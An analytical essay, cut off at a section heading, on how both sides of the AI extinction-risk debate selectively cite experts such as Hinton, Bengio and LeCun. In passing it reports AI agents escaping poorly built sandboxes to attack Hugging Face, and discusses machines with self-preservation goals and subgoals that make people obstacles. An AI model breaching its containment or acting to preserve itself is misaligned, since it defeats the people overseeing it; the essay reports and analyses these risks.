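# Selective appeals to expert authority in the debate over AI risk

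## Who the experts are and what makes an appeal to them selective

Public argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life relies heavily on experts, because few people can judge the technical case for themselves. Both sides cite scientists who can, and the most famous of those scientists disagree. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, gave the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks (ACM, 2019). These programs learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and today's chatbots are based on that work. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, but Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*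 that LeCun is not worried about it "at all".

Turing Award winners disagree about whether AI threatens human extinction, so a reader who trusts them gets two answers and can easily quote whichever winner suits. After a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning of extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that leading figures in the field had backed him. Four months earlier, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (Axios, 2026) had pointed anxious readers to LeCun and mentioned his 40-odd years of experience. The disagreement goes back at least to October 2023, when LeCun asked in a Facebook post for experts who doubted the extinction threat to speak up, and ended up debating Bengio online (The Peak, *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*).

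### The three laureates

Hinton began graduate work on AI at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when neural networks were in disrepute, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. His research on backpropagation, a procedure for tracing a network's errors back through its connections and correcting them, helped show that such networks could learn. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, which broke the records for image recognition, and Google bought the company they had formed, according to the National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). He resigned from Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI, and has since won a Nobel Prize. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto.

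Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports his explanation that he is pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. On the BBC in September 2026, he said that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate and that nobody really knows how to make one. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may come within ten, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

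Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the most cited living scientist, by the count in CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build a form of advanced AI that people can trust. In September 2026 he told a reporter that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and named the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" among the possible outcomes (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). He came to this view late, when ChatGPT changed his mind. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to fellow researchers, he admits that he minimised his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

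LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta, when he won the award. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", systems meant to predict how the physical world responds to an action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, a dead end. He thinks they do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). In Seoul in October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear because progress comes gradually across many fields. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also opposed calls to slow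 development.

### The claim in dispute

The experts disagree about whether advanced AI carries a serious chance of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control. A risk proponent says it does, and a skeptic says the chance is negligible, unproven or greatly overstated. These are three different positions, and someone who calls the danger unproven is not necessarily saying it is small.

Chivers's headline is about extinction, but Paul Christiano, one of the experts he quotes, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive. A 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade is also far more alarming than a 10% chance within a century, yet people often quote a p(doom), the debate's term for a stated probability of AI catastrophe, without its time limit or a definition of the catastrophe.

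Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions as one: whether AI will surpass people in ability, when it will do so, whether it could cause extinction, and what policy should follow. Answering one does little to settle the others. LeCun's remarks in Seoul concern present systems and the speed of progress, so a listener could accept them all and still expect machines to eventually surpass people.

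Great ability also does not settle whether extinction would follow, and Hinton's argument depends as much on a machine's goals. He gives the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, he says, while a really smart one would see that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in. More intelligence could therefore make people safer if human well-being were the system's main concern. He thinks that at present it is not, and that a system may form its own subgoals that make people an obstacle.

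Even the two worried laureates emphasize different policies. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test new models and says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Bengio compares the problem to nuclear weapons and calls for treaties and international institutions. Someone who put the risk at 1% might be more willing to support such treaties than someone who put it at 20% but thought them unworkable.

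The questions also call for different kinds of knowledge. The work that won the Turing Award bears most directly on what neural networks can learn to do. Predicting dates requires forecasting, which is a separate skill. Assessing the risk of extinction involves other fields too, since Hinton mentions cyberattacks and lethal viruses among the possible routes. LeCun blames "leaky" test environments for an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Virology and network security have their own specialists, and neither man won his prize for work in them. Policy requires economics, law and some sense of what governments will do. LeCun has made a similar distinction himself, telling people to listen to economists about jobs and not to the heads of AI companies, in the dispute that Angelo (2026) covered in *An AI ‘godfather’ says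 CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*.

### When an appeal to authority is sound

Deference means adopting a belief, or moving towards it, because experts hold it, without judging their reasons. People defer to doctors and bridge engineers every day and would be foolish not to. Deference is reasonable when the expert is competent on the specific question, when the listener gets an honest report of what the expert believes, and when the expert's peers broadly agree or the listener at least knows how they are split.

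Honesty takes more than not lying, because an expert can sincerely state a belief that comes from wishful thinking. Bengio writes that in the years when he played the risk down, he believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved, though he has not said that he deceived anyone. Someone who quotes an expert also has a duty to be honest, and can fail in it even when every quotation is accurate.

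The condition that speakers most easily forget is knowing how an expert's peers are divided. In a field of 10,000 researchers, a view that only 2% hold still has 200 people to quote for it, and some of them may well have won prizes. Quoting one of them shows that a competent person holds the view, but not how many others do. Surveys of AI researchers try to estimate that share, but their results conflict.

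The two-to-one split among the three laureates is weak evidence of what the field thinks. If only 30% of AI researchers feared extinction, a random draw of three would still contain two or more worried people about 22% of the time. If 70% feared it, the figure would be about 78%. The laureates were also not drawn at random.

An appeal to authority is a fallacy when the speaker substitutes rank for these conditions, for example by citing a prize in one subject to support an opinion in another, or by presenting one side of a divided field as the view of the whole field. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made a complaint of this kind about Hinton's 10% to 20%. He said that neither science nor research supports the number, and that it does not become scientific because a scientist said it, as 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Huang is right as a point of logic, and Hinton concedes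 much of this when he says that nobody knows how to make the estimate. Hinton's testimony still has some value. He knows neural networks about as well as anyone alive, he left Google in order to speak, and he thinks the danger is serious. That gives a layperson a reason to look into the matter, though it does not make 10% to 20% a measurement.

Quoting an expert's argument is different from deferring to the expert. Anyone can repeat Hinton's carbon dioxide example or LeCun's point about gradual progress without relying on either man's authority, and the strength of the argument then doesn't depend on who made it.

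### Choosing the expert, the test or the quotation

Citing experts can go wrong in three places, one of which is the choice of whom to cite. A campaigner might know ten professors of machine learning, four of whom fear extinction, and name only those four in a leaflet. Every professor is competent and every quotation is correct, yet the reader comes away thinking that professors agree. LeCun's call in 2023 for doubters to speak up would have produced a list with the same defect, because a list of people who answered a call for one opinion cannot show how common that opinion is. He may well have wanted to correct an imbalance he saw in the press.

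A speaker can also choose the test of expertise. Prizes, citation counts, experience of building AI systems, a record of good forecasts and independence from industry are all plausible tests, but different people pass them. For example, a podcast host who is confident that the fears are overblown might dismiss a worried philosopher because she has never trained a model. A week later he might drop that test and recommend a book by an unworried philosopher who has never trained one either.

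Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used a test much like the host's first one in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He said that many of the young people at AI companies who discuss these dangers are not really engineers and come from philosophy or the humanities. That might be a fair reason to discount them, but it doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio, who pass the test as easily as Jordan does.

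People can also be selective about which of an expert's statements they quote. For example, a professor might tell an audience that catastrophe is unlikely, perhaps one chance in twenty, and that one in twenty is far too high. A newspaper could quote her accurately by printing only "unlikely" or only "far too high".

Bengio's real statements from 2026 are also easy to quote selectively. In January he said that his new research had made him more optimistic by "a big margin", as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. By May he was warning that machines with "preservation goals" could bring extinction within ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. In November CBS News quoted him as saying that "we're racing towards huge dangers". A reader who saw only one of these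 statements would misjudge his views. The statements may well be consistent, since a researcher can grow more hopeful that a safe design exists while losing faith that companies will wait for it.

A quotation can also end up attached to a question the expert wasn't addressing. The headline on Forlini's interview applies LeCun's "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the article he uses the phrase about the recent incidents with runaway agents. This barely misrepresents LeCun, because he dismisses both worries. But if an expert feared extinction and was unconcerned about the incidents, the same error would reverse the meaning.

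### One speaker, one test

An appeal to experts is selective, in the sense that makes it a fault, when a speaker uses a criterion to choose which experts to cite but drops it once it favours the other side. Choosing among experts is not in itself a double standard. To prove the charge, a critic has to show that the speaker relied on the criterion in one case, that it also applies to a second, and that the speaker ignored it there without giving a reason to treat the two cases differently.

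A risk proponent might say that Hinton deserves belief because he won the Turing Award. LeCun won the same award in the same year for the same body of work, so her appeal is selective if she then dismisses him as a mere engineer. It is not selective if she says that two of the three laureates are worried, because she has then counted LeCun's view as evidence against her own. She might instead say that she trusts Hinton because he no longer works for an AI company. That is also consistent, provided that she gives the same credit to independent skeptics, including Jordan, who now works at a French public research institute.

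The critic also has to show that the same person holds both of the inconsistent positions. Suppose one skeptic argues that nobody should heed Hinton because computer scientists cannot foresee the effects of their inventions, and another skeptic cites LeCun as a great computer scientist. Each skeptic may be consistent even though their arguments conflict. The first may ignore LeCun as well, and the second may take Hinton seriously but find LeCun more convincing. Similarly, to show that Jordan is inconsistent, a critic would have to find him welcoming reassurance from people who are not engineers either.

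Some appeals to experts look inconsistent until the speaker gives a reason for them. LeCun sends people to economists for forecasts about jobs, yet speaks with confidence about extinction, which is not obviously a computer scientist's subject either. He could reply that a takeover depends on how machines work, while employment depends on how labour markets work. A risk proponent may find that reply weak, since Hinton's scenarios involve viruses as well as software, but they would then be disputing what extinction depends on rather than LeCun's consistency. Speakers may also change their test for who counts as an expert, as long as they say so and apply the new test to everyone.

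An organisation can be guilty of selective appeals to experts in a way that a loose camp cannot, because it publishes under its own name. If a campaign group or think tank dismisses experts in one article for their ties to industry and relies on experts with the same ties in another, it should explain to its readers why it treated them differently.

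## How people who warn of AI risk argue from expert opinion

People who warn of AI risk cite experts to support two different claims. The weaker claim is that credible experts disagree about whether AI could end human life, so nobody should dismiss the danger without considering it. The stronger claim is that the people best qualified to judge are worried, so the public should be too. A writer can easily give evidence for the weaker claim and then conclude that the public should be worried.

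### The modest version and the strong version

The modest version is stated clearly in *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, an online discussion from October 2024, just after Hinton won his Nobel Prize. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One commenter wrote that Hinton's concern is evidence that worrying "isn't silly", a weaker claim than that it "is correct". The commenter's reasons were that Hinton has deep technical knowledge, is very smart, seems sane and has no obvious stake in frightening people, except perhaps a large holding of Google shares.

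*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that until 2023, critics of the people working on AI risk could object that few modern machine-learning experts agreed with them. Warnings from Hinton and Bengio made that objection much harder to sustain. LeCun's disagreement doesn't undermine the modest version of the argument, which already assumes that experts disagree.

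The fact that a competent, sane expert like Hinton is worried doesn't prove much. LeCun is as competent and sane as Hinton, so by the same reasoning, people who warn of AI risk can't dismiss his reassurance out of hand. Skeptics who have already read the arguments for AI risk and found them weak also have little reason to reconsider because of Hinton's worry, and it can't show whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

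The strong version would settle more, but it needs more support. Anyone who uses it has to identify the best-qualified people without first looking at their opinions, then find out how those opinions divide. They also have to define "worried", since a scientist who puts the risk at 2% may be very worried. LeCun's dissent counts directly against the strong version, so anyone who relies on that version has to give a reason for preferring Hinton's view.

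Some risk proponents openly say that they cite Hinton for effect. The person who opened the 2024 discussion had changed their mind very little because of either Hinton or LeCun, and guessed that others cared about Hinton only because he helps with outreach. Another participant called him "the ultimate appeal-to-authority" and admitted that this was not a very rational argument, but thought it no worse than dismissing an idea for its low status. Citing Hinton is a fair answer to someone who sneers at the idea, but it would be less fair to use his name to persuade the public while privately thinking it is hardly evidence.

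### What Hinton and Bengio have said

Hinton did not give a probability in his early warnings. When CBS asked him in 2023 about AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable", according to Digital Trends. By the time he was a Nobel laureate, he put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, as The Conversation reports. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, write that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. The claim appears in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

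The BBC interviewed Hinton on 9 September 2026, the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. The presenter was surprised that Hinton broadly agreed with a claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, which the Chinese site 凤凰网 credits to Coxon. Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and said it would be silly to say 1%, according to the site's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). A post supporting Coxon by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), includes the same figure.

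Hinton's estimate of 10% over a decade is a bigger claim than his older figure of 10% to 20% over thirty years, because the period is shorter. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% per decade would add up to about 27% over thirty years, while the older range would be only 3.5% to 7% per decade. Hinton may not have had this arithmetic in mind, since he was reacting to somebody else's number. Even so, anyone who quotes him as having "said 10%" for years is hiding a change of view.

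Five days later Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that experts were making these estimates on instinct, and that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99% (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). If nobody knows how to calculate the risk, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1%. He might answer that people have no experience of sharing the world with something cleverer than themselves, so nobody knows enough to justify a very low number. This is a decent reason to distrust anyone who is sure of 1%, but it doesn't show that the true risk is higher.

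On 16 September Hinton helped to brief US senators in private. According to Ma, he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He later told the *Atlantic* that one argument had been well received at the briefing, a comparison between AI regulation and the Food and Drug Administration's safety checks on medicines. That argument would work for a senator who had never heard of Hinton, because it is about requiring companies to show that a product is safe and does not depend on his estimate of the risk.

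Jensen Huang of Nvidia attacked Hinton a week later, saying that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang also called predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). In October, according to Constantin, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows well that a danger can matter without being likely. Most people would refuse the bus at 1% too, so the argument does not depend on his exact figure, but it does depend on the risk being more than a guess. Staying off a bus also means giving up very little, whereas Hinton himself expects AI to bring immense benefits in medicine. By November he was warning of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview published by Kennedy (2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

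In his early warnings, Bengio relied more on uncertainty than on odds. He had spoken for years about nearer dangers such as automated weapons and biased data, and in 2023 he joined a call for a six-month pause in AI development, as Fortune (2023) reported. He said that year that existing systems were nowhere near threatening humanity's existence, but that there was "too much uncertainty" about what AI would be like in a few years. By the autumn, VentureBeat quoted him as saying that the risks were "keeping me up at night", and he wanted governments to form what The Peak called a humanity defence group. A person could accept all of this without believing that catastrophe is likely, so Bengio's 2023 statements are good evidence for the modest version but rather poor evidence for any particular probability.

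### The 2023 exchange between Hinton and LeCun

In November 2023, Hinton appealed to expert opinion directly against LeCun. The two were already arguing on the social network X, along with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and the physicist Max Tegmark. They disagreed mainly about whether deep learning understands anything and how governments should regulate AI, according to the critic Gary Marcus in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*. Hinton wrote that LeCun thinks the risk of AI taking over is minuscule, and was therefore relying heavily on his own judgement and hardly at all on the views of "many other equally qualified experts". LeCun immediately replied that he simply thought their assumptions were wrong. Benzinga reported the exchange in *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*.

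Hinton's post is an insult, but it also contains a mathematical argument. Suppose LeCun's own estimate were 0.1% and his peers' average were 10% (both figures are invented). If he gave both estimates equal weight, he would end up at about 5%. To end up at 0.2%, he would have to give his peers only about 1% of the weight. So a person who has heard from many worried peers and still reports a tiny risk must be giving their views almost no weight.

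The result depends on how one averages. Some forecasters prefer to average odds by multiplying them together and taking the root, which with equal weights would raise LeCun's estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. A skeptic could accept that tenfold rise. Hinton's argument shows that LeCun should raise his estimate if his peers are as good as he is, but it shows much less clearly by how much.

The argument should certainly apply equally to Hinton. If the test is being "equally qualified", LeCun passes it, and so do other skeptics with similar records. Hinton's post mentions the many experts who take the risk seriously but leaves out those who don't. Anyone who repeats his point has to count both groups, and the answer will then depend on the size of each, which researchers try to measure with surveys.

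Some evidence suggests that Hinton follows his own rule. The word "independent" in Yudkowsky and Soares's account suggests that the figure above 50% is his estimate before he allows for other people's opinions. If so, his public estimate of 10% to 20% may be the one he reaches after allowing for them. If his peers averaged 5%, for example, a public figure of 15% would mean that he gives his own view only about a fifth of the weight.

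Hinton's career fits the rule less well. Symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and logic, was the dominant approach when the three laureates began work on neural networks, and they persisted through a long period of little progress. All three therefore became famous by giving little weight to the opinions of equally qualified experts. Hinton has also told the BBC that a few years earlier most experts thought the danger "was just science fiction", to which the technology blog Disconnect replies that this is still the case. If most of his peers did think so, following his rule would have meant lowering his estimate substantially at the time.

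He has a partial defence. A scientist who backs an unpopular research programme mostly risks his own time, and a field benefits when a few people try unlikely things. Such a scientist can still admit that the majority is probably right. But the rule is about what to believe, and the young Hinton presumably believed that neural networks would work and wasn't just gambling on them.

Hinton could make the same reply to LeCun. LeCun claims to have found a particular mistake in a colleague's reasoning, which is a reasonable ground for discounting the conclusion. But Hinton presumably thinks that LeCun's assumptions are wrong too, and each man knows that an equally able colleague has examined his reasoning and rejected it. Neither post helps a bystander who cannot judge the assumptions, and someone who can judge them doesn't need to know how many experts are on each side.

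### Where speakers move from one version to the other

A writer can move from a modest claim to a strong one in a single sentence, by saying that the danger of AI is no longer a fringe idea and then that concern about it is the dominant view among experts. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are enough to establish the first claim, but the views of two people can't show what most experts think.

Hinton said on ABC Radio that most experts now expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, that nobody knows whether people could control such systems, and that it would be foolish to build them until somebody does. He cited most experts only for the first claim, which is about timing. The second is a claim of ignorance and the third is advice, but a listener could easily think that most experts had endorsed all three.

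Senator Bernie Sanders used the strong version when he invited his colleagues to the September briefing. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that his letter promised "some of the leading experts in the world" to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. She named three guests, Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. None of them was a skeptic, and Sanders took the danger as given in his letter, offering the experts to explain it.

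That guest list can reasonably be defended, since Cotra knew the incident first-hand and a senator who wants to hear a case for regulation has no duty to stage a debate. But Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, so the three guests cannot all have been chosen for eminence in machine learning. If they were chosen because they had studied the danger closely, a skeptic who had done the same would have qualified.

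People who warn of AI risk can also cite insiders more narrowly, as witnesses. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, he quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent researcher at OpenAI, on how quickly people in the industry are coming to depend on AI for their work (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Selsam can see that happening around him. In the same testimony, Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Selsam's standing as a witness to the present does not make that forecast any more reliable.

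The strong version of the appeal can persuade people. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes a friend who resisted the arguments about AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023, then changed his mind sharply. The post concludes that the friend moved too far. It argues that the laureates deserve more weight than most other sources because they were right about neural networks when few people were. But they failed, like nearly everyone else, to foresee the recent acceleration, so the post argues that a single expert should count for less on this subject than on most others.

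### Lists of worried experts

Two days after Coxon's resignation, the news site Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine experts who were warning about AI risk. The editors described them as top researchers and executives who had spoken up within the previous 72 hours. The list included only people who held this opinion, so it cannot show how common the opinion is. The replies to LeCun's 2023 call for doubters have the same limitation.

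The nine are also not independent of one another. Coxon himself is one of them, and several of the others were replying to his posts or to Hubinger's. People in the same companies read the same internal documents and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine strangers reaching the same view separately. Their statements still carry some weight because they used their own names, some while working for the company they were criticising.

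The headline also referred to experts who think AI could kill everyone "very soon", but at least one of the nine did not say that. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was plainly alarmed, and wrote that humanity would be lucky to find a safe path at the present pace, but he also wrote that he did not know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction".

The most useful statements in the list are about how common the opinion is, which a list of names can't establish. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's fear was "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers shared it. But these statements are weak evidence, because people know their own teams best. Turner's job was to think about how to prevent AI from killing everyone, and colleagues who do that work are more likely than most to fear that outcome.

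Zeteo's editors criticized the experts they relied on. They asked why Hubinger, whose job is alignment, had no plan for it, and doubted that Drake Thomas of Anthropic would give up his shares for a safer world, as he had said he would. An editor can consistently believe an expert's warning and blame him for helping to create the danger, but it is harder to justify suggesting that he is insincere about his motives while asking readers to take his fear at face value.

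Newspapers and websites make such lists to report that people have spoken out, which was news that week. The mistake is presenting the lists as a finding about expert opinion. The Conversation used a better method when it asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk and printed all the answers, three of which were no. Its editors still chose the experts, and five is a very small sample. Even if only 30% of all experts would say no, about one in six randomly chosen panels of five would have a majority saying no. But the question allowed either answer, so the result could have contradicted whatever the editors expected.

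### Citing Hinton and dismissing LeCun

The most serious charge against people who warn of AI risk is that the same person cites one laureate's eminence and treats another's as worthless, but a clear case is hard to find. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest, on the page that gives Hinton's figure above 50%. They cite Hinton's Nobel Prize, the more than 300 AI scientists who signed a 2023 statement on the risk, and the two of the three Turing laureates who are outspoken about the danger. Later they write that many of the field's most eminent scientists are gravely concerned, while others "wave the concerns aside without articulating much in the way of counterargument".

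That is unfair to LeCun, who has given arguments, whether good or bad, such as his point about gradual progress. Still, it is not quite a double standard, because Yudkowsky and Soares fault the skeptics for arguing poorly rather than for lacking rank. They name LeCun and Ng as eminent scientists who disagree with them, and they count LeCun among the three laureates.

They also say in their defence that readers should judge the arguments for themselves and treat the disagreement as an afterthought. They take the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. In most fields, immaturity is a sign of safety. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb. Immaturity is not reassuring in AI, they argue, because companies can make ever more powerful systems without understanding them. This is a form of the modest version, and LeCun's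 dissent strengthens it by adding to the disagreement.

They reintroduce the strong version through an analogy in which physicists "grow" bombs that they do not understand, while two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn of the danger and the remaining third scoffs. The proportion comes from the three laureates, but the analogy applies it to a whole profession. They also say that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have called thermonuclear war a serious risk of global catastrophe. That is a guess, and the comparison is unhelpful because nobody needed a theory to see that such a war would be catastrophic, whereas the experts' dispute over AI is about whether it would turn on its makers.

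A related accusation is that risk proponents have changed their standard for whose opinion counts. Before 2023, few prominent machine-learning researchers backed them, so they had an obvious motive to say that eminent researchers had never thought seriously about the problem. Someone who said so then and cites the eminence of Hinton and Bengio now would appear to have changed standards. To prove this, a critic would need both statements from the same person, and no pair from a prominent risk proponent clearly fits.

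Even with such a pair, the speaker could reply that the test was always whether an expert had thought seriously about the danger, and that Bengio, by his own account, had not done so for years. It would then be consistent to discount his 2015 view and trust his 2026 view. But the speaker must apply the same test to LeCun, who has been debating the question in public since at least 2023 and has not changed his mind. If only people who became worried count as having thought seriously, the speaker is choosing experts by their conclusion.

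The LessWrong post on the pioneers applies the same test to experts on both sides. Its author, who warns of AI risk, reasons that success with neural networks earns a researcher some trust, and that researchers whose approaches have achieved less should be given less weight. The post's two examples of the second group are Judea Pearl, who is worried about AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not.

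## How skeptics of AI risk argue from expert opinion

Skeptics who argue from expert opinion tend to make three claims that support one another: most working researchers don't share the fear of extinction, the people who know the systems best see ordinary engineering faults in incidents that frighten everyone else, and the press makes a vocal minority sound like the whole field. If all three are true, a layperson has good reason to relax, because the impression that experts are alarmed would come mostly from news coverage.

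Only a count of researchers' views can show what most of them think. The complaint that the press exaggerates experts' worry depends on the same count, since journalists who quote many worried experts aren't exaggerating if most experts are worried. The claim about engineering faults is easier to support, because one knowledgeable person can explain what went wrong and others can check the explanation.

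### Faults that engineers can fix

Discussing the attack on Hugging Face, LeCun told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He thinks they got out because OpenAI had badly designed its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test software. According to Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), he called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

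LeCun's diagnosis is useful testimony because he knows how such systems work and security specialists can check what he says. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons why AI may cause "great harm to the world". The two seem to agree about the fault but disagree about how reassuring it is that someone could have prevented it. That depends on whether companies will prevent the next one, and knowing how neural networks learn doesn't help much in predicting that.

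In a June 2023 interview with Rudyard Griffiths, who runs the Munk Debates in Toronto, LeCun offered sandboxes as a reason for calm. He said developers would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. Three years later he blamed a real incident on sandboxes that leaked. He can fairly reply that a bad sandbox doesn't show that a good one is impossible. But his 2023 argument depended on developers building good ones, and in 2026 he said many of them don't know how.

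Anyone can weigh most of his other reasons in that interview without deferring to him. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said that asking for safe human-level AI in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had designed one. He expected machines to have no wish to dominate, because evolution gave that drive to social animals such as chimpanzees and not to orangutans. He said that if engineers couldn't make advanced AI safe, they wouldn't build it, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

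In an interview with Griffiths for the same event, Bengio responded to the point about drives by arguing that a machine doesn't need to inherit a wish for power. He said almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running and to control its surroundings, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. The two men disagree about how goals affect a capable system, and readers can follow that dispute without knowing what prizes either has won.

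LeCun's authority matters much more when he claims to have a remedy. He told Griffiths, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." In the same answer he said nobody had built it yet and he didn't know whether it worked. He proposes a system whose behaviour is governed by fixed objectives and safety constraints. A layperson can't assess an unbuilt design and has to rely mainly on LeCun's confidence in it. Bengio, who also has a design he hopes will be safe, is still worried.

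LeCun's forecasts about technology give some indication of how far to trust that confidence. He told Griffiths that the language models behind chatbots, which predict one word after another, would disappear within five years. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, had reported a similar prediction a week earlier. The five years end in June 2028, and companies still build their leading systems on such models.

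LeCun also called language models "intrinsically unsafe" in 2023, but in Seoul in October 2026 he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, as 박 reported. Both statements could be true if fine-tuning works on weak systems and fails on strong ones, but that is close to what the worried experts believe. LeCun would presumably answer that language models will never be strong enough for this to matter. He said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are large, because people use both to build AI.

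Much of LeCun's reassurance is about timing. He has said that people should build something cleverer than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. Bengio told Griffiths that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments have spent decades doing little about climate change. LeCun could therefore be right about timing without answering Bengio's concern.

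### Claims about what most researchers think

In October 2023, LeCun called on a "silent majority" of unworried AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He argued that the doomsday threats were imaginary and that people should pay more attention to facts than to hypotheticals, according to The Peak. Such a majority could exist, because public statements may well overstate how worried the field is. Researchers who fear extinction have a strong motive to say so, while those who don't fear it have little reason to write about it.

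Suppose that 20% of researchers are worried and half of them speak out, while only 2% of the rest do. Out of every 100 researchers, ten would warn the public and one or two would reassure it, so about 86% of those speaking out would be worried, though only 20% of the field is. These numbers are invented, and the bias could also run the other way if worried researchers keep quiet to protect their careers. The only way to find out is to ask researchers who haven't volunteered their views.

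The research group AI Impacts had already surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences when LeCun made his call. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, with human extinction as the example. LeCun could have been right about the majority if he meant that most researchers thought extinction unlikely, since someone who gives such an outcome a 5% chance doesn't expect it to happen. If he meant that most saw no danger at all, the figure is evidence against his claim, just as it is against the claim that most expected disaster.

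By October 2026 there was more evidence, but it was mixed. When Cerf asked Jordan whether Coxon's fear of extinction reflected a concern he saw daily among young researchers, Jordan replied, "Not among researchers". Cerf had asked about the people around him, and Jordan works at a public institute in Paris. His answer is probably as accurate about his colleagues as Anna Wang's opposite report was about hers at Anthropic. Neither report represents the whole field. As a claim about the field, Jordan's is false, because several researchers had warned of extinction under their own names only weeks before.

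Jordan's answer also depends on whom he counts as a researcher, because he doesn't consider many of the worried young staff at AI companies to be real engineers. If he excludes people for working at such a company and fearing extinction, no amount of worry inside the companies could count against him. Skeptics have a better source in a survey in which only 3% of respondents named extinction as their main worry, though the others may still take extinction seriously.

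Even a confirmed majority might be wrong. Tegmark told Griffiths that three years earlier most AI researchers had expected machines to need decades to master language, and that "they were all wrong". This weakens the skeptics' appeal to majority opinion, but also every other appeal to AI researchers' forecasts, including those Tegmark makes.

### Whether the press amplifies a minority

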